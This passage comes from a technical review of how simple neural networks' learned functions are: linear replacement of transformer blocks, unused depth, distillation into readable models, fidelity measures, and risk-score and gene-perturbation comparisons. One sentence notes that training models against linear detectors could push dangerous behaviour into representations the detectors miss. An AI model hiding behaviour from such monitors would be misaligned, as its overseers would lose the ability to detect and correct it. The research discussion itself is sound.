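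A block's linearity varies irregularly with depth but is fairly stable across kinds of text. When Whipp compared encyclopedia articles with *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, the profiles across layers correlated at 0.95 to 0.99. The second block of GPT-2 had an R-squared of 0.95, compared with 0.45 for that of Pythia-160m, which has the same width, depth and activation function. Whipp concludes that training determines linearity, not architecture. But Balogh points out that GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP block, while Pythia runs them in parallel, which may leave more work for the MLP block. Neither set of experiments separates this from the effects of training.

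### Predicting which tokens need it

A block may need its nonlinearity for only a minority of tokens. Balogh compared the loss on each token with and without the replacement. In the middle of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase in loss was 0.003, which means that the probability of the correct token fell by about 0.3%. For the worst 5% of tokens, the loss rose by at least 0.45, which means that the probability fell by more than a third.

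Balogh then trained a *gate*, a logistic regression that uses a token's activations to send it to either the full MLP block or the linear map. In GPT-2 models, the gates sent 25% to 56% of tokens to the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. But they predicted poorly which tokens needed the full block, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.61. If linearizing a whole block raises perplexity by 2%, sending a random 40% of tokens to the linear map should raise it by only about 0.8%, so the small increase is weak evidence that the gates choose tokens well.

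At four of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 Medium, the gated model was up to 0.1% better than the original. Balogh takes this as a sign that the full blocks overfit. It could also be chance, since each layer's result is for the best of four gates, measured on 12,000 tokens.

A token's identity did not predict whether it needed nonlinearity, although the gates at first seemed to separate function words such as "the" from content words. Balogh listed 221 tokens that needed nonlinearity in one set of Wikipedia articles and measured their need for it again in other articles. The correlation between the two sets of measurements was only 0.04, and on fiction it was −0.06. Thirteen features of each token, including its frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variance in how much it needed nonlinearity.

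Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends on context. In the last layer, the full gate had an AUC of 0.609. A gate that received only the contextual part of the activations did almost as well (0.605), but so did one that received only the token's type (0.607). The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the need for nonlinearity depends on context. Nobody can yet describe in advance the inputs on which such a block is effectively linear.

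### Were some blocks harmful?

Balogh goes further and argues that four MLP blocks in the middle of GPT-2 Medium were "actively harmful". The evidence is that replacing them with fixed linear maps and training the rest of the model further reduced perplexity by 10.2%. The original model, however, also improves with further training on the same text:

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity |
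|---|---|
| Four blocks linearized, no further training | +17.9% |
| Four blocks linearized, 2,000 training steps | −10.2% |
| Four blocks linearized, training continued | −13.5% |
| Original blocks, ordinary fine-tuning | −14.8% |
| Four blocks with gates between linear and full versions | −17.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning beat both linearized versions, so the improvement came from the extra training. Even after further training, the linearized model remained slightly worse than the fine-tuned original. The gated model beat the original, with a perplexity of 19.0 compared with about 19.6. But it kept the nonlinear blocks and gave them about a third of the weight, so this result suggests that adding a linear path helps, not that the nonlinear path does harm.

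The finding that five blocks of GPT-2 Medium could be linearized "at zero cost" has the same problem, because it compares a model that had further training with one that had none. Whipp avoided this by giving the original block the same extra training as its replacements. For GPT-2's second block, training the original reduced perplexity by 20.7, while the best replacement reduced it by 17.3 and the linear map by 6.9.

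### Replacing several blocks

Linearizing several layers at once can raise perplexity by much more than their individual effects would suggest. In GPT-2 Medium, linearizing any one of layers 4 to 15 raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%. If these increases compounded, linearizing all twelve would raise it by at most about 34%. When Balogh linearized all twelve without further training, perplexity rose by 246%.

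Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found the same in Mistral 7B, a larger model. Replacing both the attention and the MLP of the last layer with a single linear map raised perplexity by 1.7, from a baseline of about 11. Deleting only that layer's MLP block raised it by 3.1, so the linear map captured something useful. But replacing five layers one after another raised perplexity by 151.

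Salfati explains that each replacement leaves an error in the residual stream, and these errors add up. Later layers also receive inputs unlike those they normally get, so linear maps fit them less well. Over the five replacements, R-squared fell from 0.94 to 0.60. A block's linearity is therefore relative to its reference distribution, the inputs it receives in the intact network.

In the intact Mistral 7B, the R-squared of a linear map predicting what a layer adds to the residual stream rose from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.93 in the last. Salfati interprets this as early layers building features nonlinearly and late layers refining them almost linearly. But the map takes only one token at a time, while attention brings in information from others, so even a layer that averaged neighbouring tokens, which is a linear operation, would get a low score. All the figures may also be too high,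 because Salfati apparently scored the maps on the same 8,192 tokens used to fit them, which is only twice the number of inputs to each map.

Keeping most of the variance doesn't preserve a model's predictions. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Salfati kept only the 256 directions of the residual stream with the most variance, out of 768. These held about 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity rose from 47 to 145. With only eight directions, which held 95% of the variance, perplexity rose to 3,441.

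### Unused depth

The crudest way to replace a layer is to delete it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for a run of consecutive layers whose input and output pointed in nearly the same direction. They deleted it and repaired some of the damage with a small amount of fine-tuning. Accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test hardly changed until they had removed about half of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen. Beyond those points, it dropped to the level of guessing.

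The deleted layers had still been contributing to the model's predictions. Loss on ordinary text rose steadily with each layer removed, and scores on grade-school math and on choosing the right ending for a passage fell with any amount of pruning. A multiple-choice test can miss large changes in the function, since the model only has to rank the right option above three others.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied what the later layers do, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. Layers in the second half added less to the residual stream than those in the first. Skipping a second-half layer had little effect on what later layers computed or on the predictions for later tokens, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an early layer. The second half therefore seems to adjust the probabilities for the next token, with its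 layers working largely independently of one another.

They also expected harder problems to use more layers, but found no sign of this. The depth at which layers influenced later tokens was the same for easy and difficult mathematics problems, and for questions requiring few or many steps. When they fitted linear maps from the layers of a small Qwen model to those of a larger one, layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model appears to spread similar computations over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found underused depth in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning.

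Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found some evidence to the contrary. They gave models short family stories and asked how two people were related, which took between two and ten steps of reasoning. Every answer was a single token, whereas the earlier studies had averaged over all the tokens of longer answers. At each layer, they applied the model's final output step to the residual stream to see which answer scored highest. In several of the larger models, the answers to easy questions appeared a few layers before the answers to hard ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Models fine-tuned on the task used their depth more adaptively, especially when they didn't have to preserve their general language ability. Layers that seem idle on average may therefore matter for hard inputs.

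### How nearly linear layers add up

Exactly linear layers always compose into a linear function, but nearly linear layers may not. For example, each layer of a network might rotate every point in a plane about the origin by an angle of 0.1 radians times the point's distance from the origin. Outer points turn slightly further than inner ones, so the layer isn't quite linear. If both coordinates of the points follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the layer's linearity score is 0.995, and it is still 0.88 if we subtract the input and score only the change.

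After 50 such layers, a point at distance 1 has turned by 5 radians and a point at distance 2 by 10, so the cloud has wound into a tight spiral. The linearity score of the whole function is now below 0.001:

| Number of layers | Linearity score of the whole function |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.16 |
| 50 | below 0.001 |

Here the deviations from linearity in different layers all push in the same direction, so they accumulate much faster than unrelated deviations, for which we would expect a score of about 0.995⁵⁰, or 0.78. This can also happen in a real network, because training adjusts all its layers together. A whole model's linearity therefore has to be tested on the whole model.

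Beren Millidge makes a different case for linearity in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* (2023), based on how surprisingly well linear methods work inside networks. Linear probes find concepts, deleting a few directions can remove a concept, and moving along a direction in an image generator's internal space can add sunglasses to a face. Even averaging the weights of two models can produce a working model. Millidge argues that if concepts are mostly directions, people could measure and control them with simple tools, perhaps including lie detectors.

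One commenter replied that the claim was easy to check by comparing f(x + y) with f(x) + f(y) on real inputs, and expected the claim to fail. Millidge answered that the hypothesis was about an internal space where concepts can be added and scaled, not about the function from input to output, which is clearly nonlinear. Under this hypothesis, one nonlinear function maps the input into the internal space and another maps that space to the output. This could be true even of a network whose learned function is extremely complicated.

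Another objection is that some of the evidence concerns linearity in the weights rather than in the inputs. The function a·sin(x) + b·cos(y), for example, is linear in the constants a and b but not in the inputs x and y. If averaging the weights of two models works, that suggests the output is roughly linear in the weights over some range, but it isn't evidence of how the output depends on the inputs.

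Commenters also suspected a selection effect, since researchers know linear algebra well and look for what they can find with it. Millidge had listed this in the original post as the way the argument could fail. Training models against linear detectors could also push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations that those detectors miss.

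## How is a network distilled into a simple model, and how is the copy judged?

Distillation trains a second model, the *student*, on the outputs of the whole network, the *teacher*. The student can be small enough to read, unlike a network whose parts have been replaced with linear maps. If a student that small matches the teacher closely, the learned function is simple on the inputs tested. The procedure extends the linear surrogate test to a chosen class of simple models, such as decision trees, rule lists (if-then rules tried in order), additive models or sparse linear scores (weighted sums of a few inputs). One fits a small model from that class to the network's outputs, measures its fidelity on fresh inputs, and allows larger models until fidelity stops rising.

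The tree size at which fidelity levels off is evidence of how simple the network's function is. Fidelity alone is weak evidence, because a large enough tree can match almost any function.

The surrogate's size also depends on its class. Suppose a network computes the sum of ten independent inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. A linear surrogate matches it exactly with eleven constants. A tree that splits every input once, at 0.5, has 1,024 leaves and an R-squared of only 0.75. Someone who tried only trees would think this function was complicated, so it is worth trying several classes.

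Fidelity can also level off and then rise again as the tree grows. Suppose the rule is "yes if x₁ and x₂ are both positive", and each input is independently positive half the time. A tree with a single leaf, which always outputs "no", agrees with the rule on 75% of inputs. The best tree with two leaves also agrees on 75%, but a tree with three leaves agrees on 100%. For the parity of ten random bits, every tree less than ten questions deep agrees on 50% of inputs.

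### Querying the network at each branch

Ordinary tree algorithms divide a fixed set of examples at every branch, so they choose the lower splits using very few examples. TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), avoids this by running the network on new inputs. At each branch, it draws random inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that branch until it has at least 1,000 examples to choose the split.

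TREPAN first splits the leaf with the largest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf. If 20% of inputs reach one leaf and the tree matches the network on 90% of them, the value is 0.02. A leaf with a reach of 5% and a fidelity of 50% has a value of 0.025, so TREPAN would split it first. A split can test a single condition or require, for example, at least two of three conditions.

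Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 splits and tested them on four yes-or-no tasks. C4.5 is a standard tree algorithm that learns from the true labels. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows how often the network and the TREPAN tree would agree if their errors were unrelated.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Agreement if errors were unrelated |
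|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 72% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 81% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 87% |
| Party of members of Congress, from votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 84% |

The heart disease tree clearly copies its network. The promoter tree agrees with its network only about five percentage points more often than an unrelated model of the same accuracy would, so it describes that network poorly even though it classifies fairly accurately.

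TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task. With unlimited data, as with linear surrogates, learning from a good network should bring no advantage over learning from the true labels. But the heart disease data cover only 303 patients, and the network can label as many new examples as the tree needs. Linear models need fewer examples. In the tables of Eshbaugh's *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* (2025), the linear surrogate for insurance costs and the ordinary regression both have an R-squared of 0.784. (The puzzling 0.67 in the text is identical to four digits to the linearity score for concrete, so it is probably a copying error.)

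TREPAN draws each input separately from its own distribution, which produces combinations that never occur in real data. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) reduces this problem by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the training data and sampling from that. Inputs are still independent within each bell curve, but the mixture can capture some of the correlation between them. For each leaf, the algorithm samples directly from the part of the mixture that reaches it. The resulting trees had higher fidelity than those built by CART, a standard tree algorithm, on all 12 problems tested, though often only slightly. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, the extracted tree scored 0.956 and the CART tree 0.949.

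Bastani and colleagues also extracted a tree with 31 nodes from a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicted diabetes. The tree classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk if they also had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. The data were consistent with this, since patients in this group with no previous visit had a higher risk. A hospital that relied on the forest might therefore withdraw preventive care from people who needed it.

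The number of nodes is only a rough guide to how readable a tree is. In a test with 46 graduate students, 91% correctly worked out which parts of the diabetes tree applied to a certain group of patients, but only 65% did the same with a much shorter rule list.

### Distill-and-Compare

An outside auditor often can't query a model and has only a table of past cases with the model's scores and what later happened. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) fits two models to such a table, a *mimic model* that predicts the score and an *outcome model* that predicts the real outcome. Both are additive models, with optional interactions between pairs of inputs, so the auditor can subtract one model's curve for an input from the other's. If the mimic model's curve for age is higher than the outcome model's at 30, the score assigns 30-year-olds more risk than the outcomes justify.

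The subtraction makes sense only if both models use the same scale. The outcome model uses logits, so Tan and colleagues first check whether the score is linear in the logit of the observed outcome rate. If it isn't, they apply an increasing function to the score to make it linear. They then refit both models on many random splits of the data to get a 95% confidence interval for each difference.

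They tried the method on four risk scores, two of which had a partly known answer:

- **Stop-and-Frisk.** A published formula for the chance that someone stopped by New York police has a weapon gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 features, the mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of 0.
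- **Chicago Police.** This score predicts involvement in a shooting. The police say it uses eight of the 16 features in the data, and the mimic's curves were flat for the other eight, which include race and sex. The outcome model did find useful information in those eight.
- **Lending Club.** This company rates loans. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans from 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. The effect was much smaller in the score than in the outcomes, perhaps because the company was slow to update its model.
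- **COMPAS.** This commercial score predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The two models agreed on the effect of previous offences, but the score assigned more risk to African Americans and women than the outcomes justified, and less to white people and men. It also rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low-risk, while the outcome model put them among the highest.

The data may lack some of the inputs that a score uses. If a missing input affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic and the outcome model should make their largest errors on the same cases. For COMPAS, the correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13, and for the other three scores it was close to zero. So the COMPAS data, which the news organisation ProPublica obtained from a Florida county, probably lack an important input.

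*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) criticizes ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS because a variable can be important in a surrogate without being important to the original. In Tan and colleagues' mimic, race may stand in for missing inputs that are correlated with it. They include race deliberately, to learn whether a score treats groups differently even if it never receives race as an input. Their finding about race is evidence about the pattern of COMPAS scores, but it doesn't show that COMPAS uses race.

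Tan and colleagues also compared increasingly flexible classes of mimic models. The table shows their typical error (the root mean square) in points on each score.

| Score and its range | Linear | Additive | Additive with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-Frisk (0–5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Lending Club (2–36) | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago Police (0–500) | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
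| COMPAS (1–10) | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

For Lending Club, replacing straight lines with curves removes over a third of the squared error, and more complex models improve on that only slightly. The predictable part of the score is therefore nearly additive in these inputs, but not linear. For Chicago, the forest has about a third less squared error than the linear model, and pairwise interactions account for only part of that gain.

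For COMPAS, the mimic's fidelity levels off almost immediately, but at too low a level to suggest a simple function. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, an error of 2.0 would correspond to an R-squared of about 0.5. More data hardly helped. The error was 2.1 with 1,000 training cases and 1.98 with 3,000 more cases than the original data set. The most likely reason is that COMPAS uses inputs the auditor doesn't have, and the mimic can't show how simple COMPAS is as a function of those inputs.

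### Agreement by chance

Suppose a network outputs "no" for 95% of cases. A surrogate that always outputs "no" has 95% fidelity and has learned nothing about which cases get a "yes". A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is how often two unrelated models would agree if they gave "yes" and "no" as often as these two do. For the surrogate that always outputs "no", both kinds of agreement are 95%, so κ is 0.

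Now suppose a better surrogate is tested on 100 cases. It finds three of the network's five "yes" cases and adds one false one. It agrees with the network on 97 cases, only slightly more than the 95 it would match by always answering "no". Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.96, or 91.4%, so κ is 0.65. Even this surrogate misses 40% of the network's "yes" cases, so fidelity is also worth reporting separately for "yes" and "no" outputs.

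For yes-or-no models, Bastani and colleagues measure fidelity with the F1 score, which combines the share of the network's "yes" cases that the surrogate also labels "yes" with the share of the surrogate's "yes" cases that match the network. A surrogate that always outputs "no" gets an F1 of 0. But F1 depends on which answer counts as "yes". If the network outputs "yes" for 95% of cases, a surrogate that always outputs "yes" has an F1 of 0.97, while κ is again 0.

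A surrogate's average fidelity can also be high when it matches the network poorly for one group of people. If fidelity is 98% for nine-tenths of the population and 70% for the rest, the average is still about 95%. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that such gaps can vary greatly between explanation methods on the same data, and recommends measuring fidelity separately for each group.

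### Students that are accurate but not faithful

Correcting for how often each answer occurs isn't enough, because two accurate classifiers also agree whenever both are right. This is why Nakkiran and colleagues needed a null model. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) control for this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by training a second student the same way, but from an unrelated teacher. If the second student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from both models being accurate. When they distilled groups of five image networks into single networks, the best method reached 86% agreement on CIFAR-100, and students of unrelated teachers often did nearly as well.

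They also distilled a 56-layer network into a student with the same architecture, which could in principle have copied it perfectly. When trained on only the original training images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it was not a perfect copy, which would have made the same mistakes. As they added synthetic images, the student agreed with the teacher more often and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's, but agreement on test images stayed below 80%.

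*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports that fidelity stayed below 100% on every dataset and at every dataset size, although students that agreed more with their teachers gained more accuracy from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher.

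*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) distills networks into readable circuits of logic gates on 20 tabular datasets. One circuit predicts hepatitis C from four of 12 features by counting votes, and classifies one patient as diseased by eight votes to seven. The best distilled circuits were more accurate than their teachers on heart disease (86.6% compared with 83.8%) and eye movements (58.7% compared with 56.7%), but much less accurate on letter recognition (75.5% compared with 97.0%).

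Suh and Jha report the circuits' accuracy but not their fidelity to the teachers, and they trained the circuits to match both the true labels and the teachers' outputs, so these results aren't evidence of what the teachers compute. A test of what a network has learned should fit the student to the network's outputs alone, as Stanton and colleagues did in their main experiments.

### When the fitting fails

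Low fidelity can also come from poor fitting, so it doesn't prove that the teacher is too complex for the student. Stanton and colleagues distilled a 20-layer network into a student of the same design. The student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The teacher's own weights would have given 100%, but training didn't reach them. A student whose starting weights were a blend of 25% teacher and 75% random still ended up as a poor copy, but one that started with 37.5% teacher reached nearly 100% agreement.

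Most tree algorithms have a similar weakness because they choose one split at a time. If a network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two random bits is 1, no first split improves the match, and the algorithm may stop even though a tree with four leaves would match perfectly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that existing methods for finding the best possible tree or rule list of a given size could be run on a network's outputs instead of true labels. Low fidelity would then mean that no model of that size fits those outputs well. The survey also describes how Vidal and Schiffer turned a random forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every input, though even checking whether a tree and a forest are equivalent is computationally hard in general.

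One can calculate the fidelity of some simplifications in advance. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) starts with a classifier that is already a short formula and predicts how well an even simpler rule will preserve its ranking of cases. On three financial datasets, the average prediction error was 0.017, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On a fourth, where many cases had tied scores, it was 0.236.

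Fitting a separate student to each input makes high fidelity easier to achieve. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) fits a sparse linear model around every input, using nearby data and the teacher's prediction for that input. This can explain individual predictions, but like other local tests, it doesn't show that the whole function is simple.

Researchers can also use distillation to compare the complexity of two networks. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, trained transformers to distinguish jets (sprays of particles from a collision) that came from gluons from those that came from W bosons. Some were also penalised for changing their output when the same jet was described from a moving viewpoint. Both kinds were about 94% accurate. Glowacki then distilled one network of each kind, with about 1.26 million parameters, into its own 488,000-parameter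 student. The penalised network's student learned faster and ended with a lower error, and Glowacki concludes that the penalised network had learned a simpler function.

That may be right, since the penalised network's loss was also much less sensitive to changes in its weights, and its accuracy fell less when Glowacki added noise to the inputs. But the comparison uses only one teacher of each kind, and the student's error is the squared difference between logits, without dividing by their variance. The penalty also gets smaller when all the logits shrink, and halving every logit would cut the student's squared error to a quarter without making the function any simpler. A student with 488,000 parameters also isn't readable, so the experiment can at most show which network is simpler.

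### Different trees with the same fidelity

Many different students can match the same teacher well. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, distilled the same random forest into trees 100 times, each time with new random queries. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of inputs whether the limit was 10,000, 100,000 or a million queries per split, but all 100 had the same structure only when the limit was a million. Fidelity therefore could not be used to tell whether the trees' structure would vary between repetitions.

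The reason is that two different trees can be almost equally good. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, calculate how many queries it takes to choose reliably between two candidates:

n > 2z²σ²/d²

Here d is the difference between their average errors, σ is the standard deviation of the difference on single inputs, and z is 1.645 if one accepts a 5% chance that a new sample would reverse the choice. If two yes-or-no trees give different answers on 9% of inputs and their fidelity differs by 0.1 percentage points, then σ is 0.3, d is 0.001, and n is about 490,000. If the difference were a full percentage point, 4,900 queries would be enough.

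Even with many queries, repeated distillation doesn't always produce the same tree. The 2018 paper also distilled a forest that diagnosed severe depression from an 88-item questionnaire. The resulting tree reaches a diagnosis after at most five questions and agrees with the forest on 90% of cases. With up to 500,000 queries per split, the most common structure still appeared in only 86 of 100 repetitions. When Bastani and colleagues compared pairs of trees extracted from their diabetes forest, 52% of the corresponding splits were identical with 2,000 queries per split, and 67% with 20,000.

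This instability matters less if people use the tree itself to make decisions, because the tree is then the actual decision procedure. But if the tree is meant to describe the teacher, a split that depends on the random choice of inputs is of little use. A simple check is to repeat the distillation several times and report only the splits that recur.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity, matching a model on every case in the data, and still use entirely different features, as long as those features are closely correlated with the ones the model uses. They built a bail classifier that used race and gender, and an explanation of it that instead mentioned previous time in jail and missed court dates. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when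 they saw its actual rules. If the match is perfect, no test on ordinary cases can reveal such a substitution, as with the aftershock network's mirrored inputs. Detecting it requires changing race or gender alone in the model's inputs and checking whether the output changes.

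## Where have simple models matched complex ones, and what did the match show?

In most of the well-known cases where a simple model matched a complex one, researchers compared the models' accuracy, not their outputs.

### How far equally accurate models can disagree

Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right in 65% of cases can agree in as few as 30% of them, which happens when they are never wrong about the same case. With three or more models, not every pair can disagree this often, because at least two of any three must give the same answer. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) derives a formula for the lowest possible average agreement between pairs for any number of models. At 65% accuracy, this minimum is 30% for two models and 54% for 78.

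Real models usually share many of their mistakes. Singh and Castillo collected 78 scoring rules of similar accuracy that predict whether people released from prisons in Catalonia will return. Two rules picked at random agreed on 91% of the people in the test set, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Yet the rules weighted the same features quite differently.

Searching for disagreement between models reveals more of it. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, fitted the most accurate linear classifier to data on re-arrests in Broward County, Florida, then searched for another that was at most one percentage point less accurate but disagreed with the first as often as possible. The two disagreed on 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one classifier within the one-point limit disagreed with the first. When they varied only the training settings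 of an ordinary logistic regression, these figures were 7% and 10%. High agreement among similarly trained models is therefore weak evidence that a different kind of model with the same accuracy would agree with them.

Disagreement between models also lowers accuracy less when the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose each person's true chance of reoffending is either 35% or 65%. The best possible model is right 65% of the time, and a model that gives the opposite answer for a random 10% of people is still right 62% of the time. If the true chances were 1% and 99%, the same disagreement would lower accuracy from 99% to 89%. In experiments on synthetic data, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) also found more conflicting predictions where the classes were harder to separate.

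### Criminal risk scores

The best-known match involves COMPAS, the commercial risk score that Tan and colleagues studied with Distill-and-Compare. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested how well it predicted whether defendants in Broward County would reoffend within two years. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that COMPAS was right for 65.4% of defendants and a logistic regression on seven features for 66.6%. A regression on only age and the number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

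These figures compare accuracy only. Dressel and Farid also asked people recruited online to make the same predictions, and those people's outputs have been compared with COMPAS's. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the participants' pooled answers were right for 67% of 1,000 defendants, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, but that the two agreed on only 69.2% of defendants. Unrelated errors would have produced agreement on about 55%, so their errors were related, but they still differed on nearly a third of defendants. The pooled answers alone were right for roughly 163 defendants, and COMPAS alone was right for roughly 145.

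One of the two objections that equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, raised in its *Official Response to Science Advances* was that the risk score has six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid mentioned. This is partly right. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes the documentation, in which the score combines two ages with several scales, and the scales for the general score draw on 26 questionnaire items. The score therefore uses far fewer than 137 pieces of information, but many more than two.

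The other objection was that Dressel and Farid had probably tested the two-feature rule on the same data they used to develop it. That would make little difference for a rule with three constants fitted to thousands of cases. Even with 18 features, the best linear classifier Marx and colleagues fitted to the Broward data had an error of 32.7% on the training data and 33.4% on new cases. However, equivant is right that data from one county can't show how well the rule would work elsewhere.

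Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, mainly criticised the test of human judgment. Unlike judges, the participants saw only relevant facts and learned after each answer whether they had been right. This objection doesn't affect the two-feature rule.

A more serious problem is that accuracy is a coarse measure. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got similar results, with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression on five features. For violent crime, both scored 89%, but only 11% of these defendants were re-arrested, so always predicting "no" would have scored the same. In two other datasets, adding ten features such as employment and substance use improved a regression's ranking of people by risk but hardly changed its accuracy, so the extra features would have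 seemed useless to someone who looked only at accuracy.

The Broward data also make COMPAS look more useful than it is when judged by accuracy. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had included too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting this hardly changes the accuracy of COMPAS, but it raises the accuracy of always predicting that a defendant won't reoffend from 55% to 64%, so matching COMPAS in accuracy is not much of an achievement.

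Rudin and colleagues tried to infer what COMPAS computes from its scores. They looked at the lowest score anyone received at each age, assuming that this person had no other risk factors. The lowest general scores fell by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50 and by 0.021 after that. The documentation describes the effect of age as linear. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* raises the possibility that COMPAS transforms age before using it, which would make the documentation consistent with these changing rates.

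When Rudin and colleagues subtracted this age curve, even flexible models could predict little of the remaining score from criminal history. COMPAS therefore seems to depend strongly on age but only weakly on criminal history, while the two-feature rule relies on both. If so, the rule and COMPAS compute quite different functions even though they are equally accurate. The evidence is indirect, because the data lack many questionnaire answers and may record criminal history differently from COMPAS.

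### The effects of changing genes

Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a gene in a cell and measure how the activity of other genes changes. There are too many combinations of genes to test in the laboratory, so several groups have trained deep networks to predict the results. Some of these networks, called single-cell foundation models, first learn from data on millions of cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep models, five of them foundation models. The first test used an experiment that had activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, and then had to predict the results for the other 62 pairs. The team repeated this with five random splits. For comparison, they used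 a formula that needs no data on pairs:

prediction for A and B = result for A + result for B − result for untreated cells

The results are logarithms of gene activity, so adding them multiplies the changes in activity. If activating A doubles the activity of some third gene and activating B triples it, the formula predicts a sixfold increase. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues measured the distance between predicted and observed activity across the 1,000 most active genes. All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than the formula.

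The formula works well because the effects are nearly additive. The 124 pairs and 1,000 measured genes give 124,000 combinations, and only 5,035 of them (4%) departed detectably from the formula. A deep model could have improved on the formula by predicting these departures, but none predicted them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

The accuracy comparison doesn't show that the networks had learned to add, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also looked at the outputs. For most genes, three of the models gave the same prediction whichever genes the experiment had activated, and the predictions of two others varied much less than the measurements. These networks had learned a simpler function than their architecture allows, but it was closer to a constant than to a sum.

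In the second test, the models predicted the effects of perturbing genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. The baselines were the average result over all perturbations in the training data and a linear model that describes each gene by ten numbers. On three datasets, none of the deep models consistently beat either baseline. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) found that a simple baseline beat the best deep models. *Systema* (Viñas Torné and colleagues, 2025) found that simple averages did about as well as three deep models across ten datasets.

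### The dispute over metrics

In October 2025, Miller and colleagues replied in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that the metrics were largely at fault. To see how this can happen, suppose activating a gene changes 20 of 1,000 measured genes by one unit each, and the measurement noise for every gene has a variance of 0.09.

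| Prediction | Error from noise | Error of the prediction itself | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in any gene | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| All 20 changes correct, but off by 0.15 on the other 980 genes | 90 | 22 | 112 |

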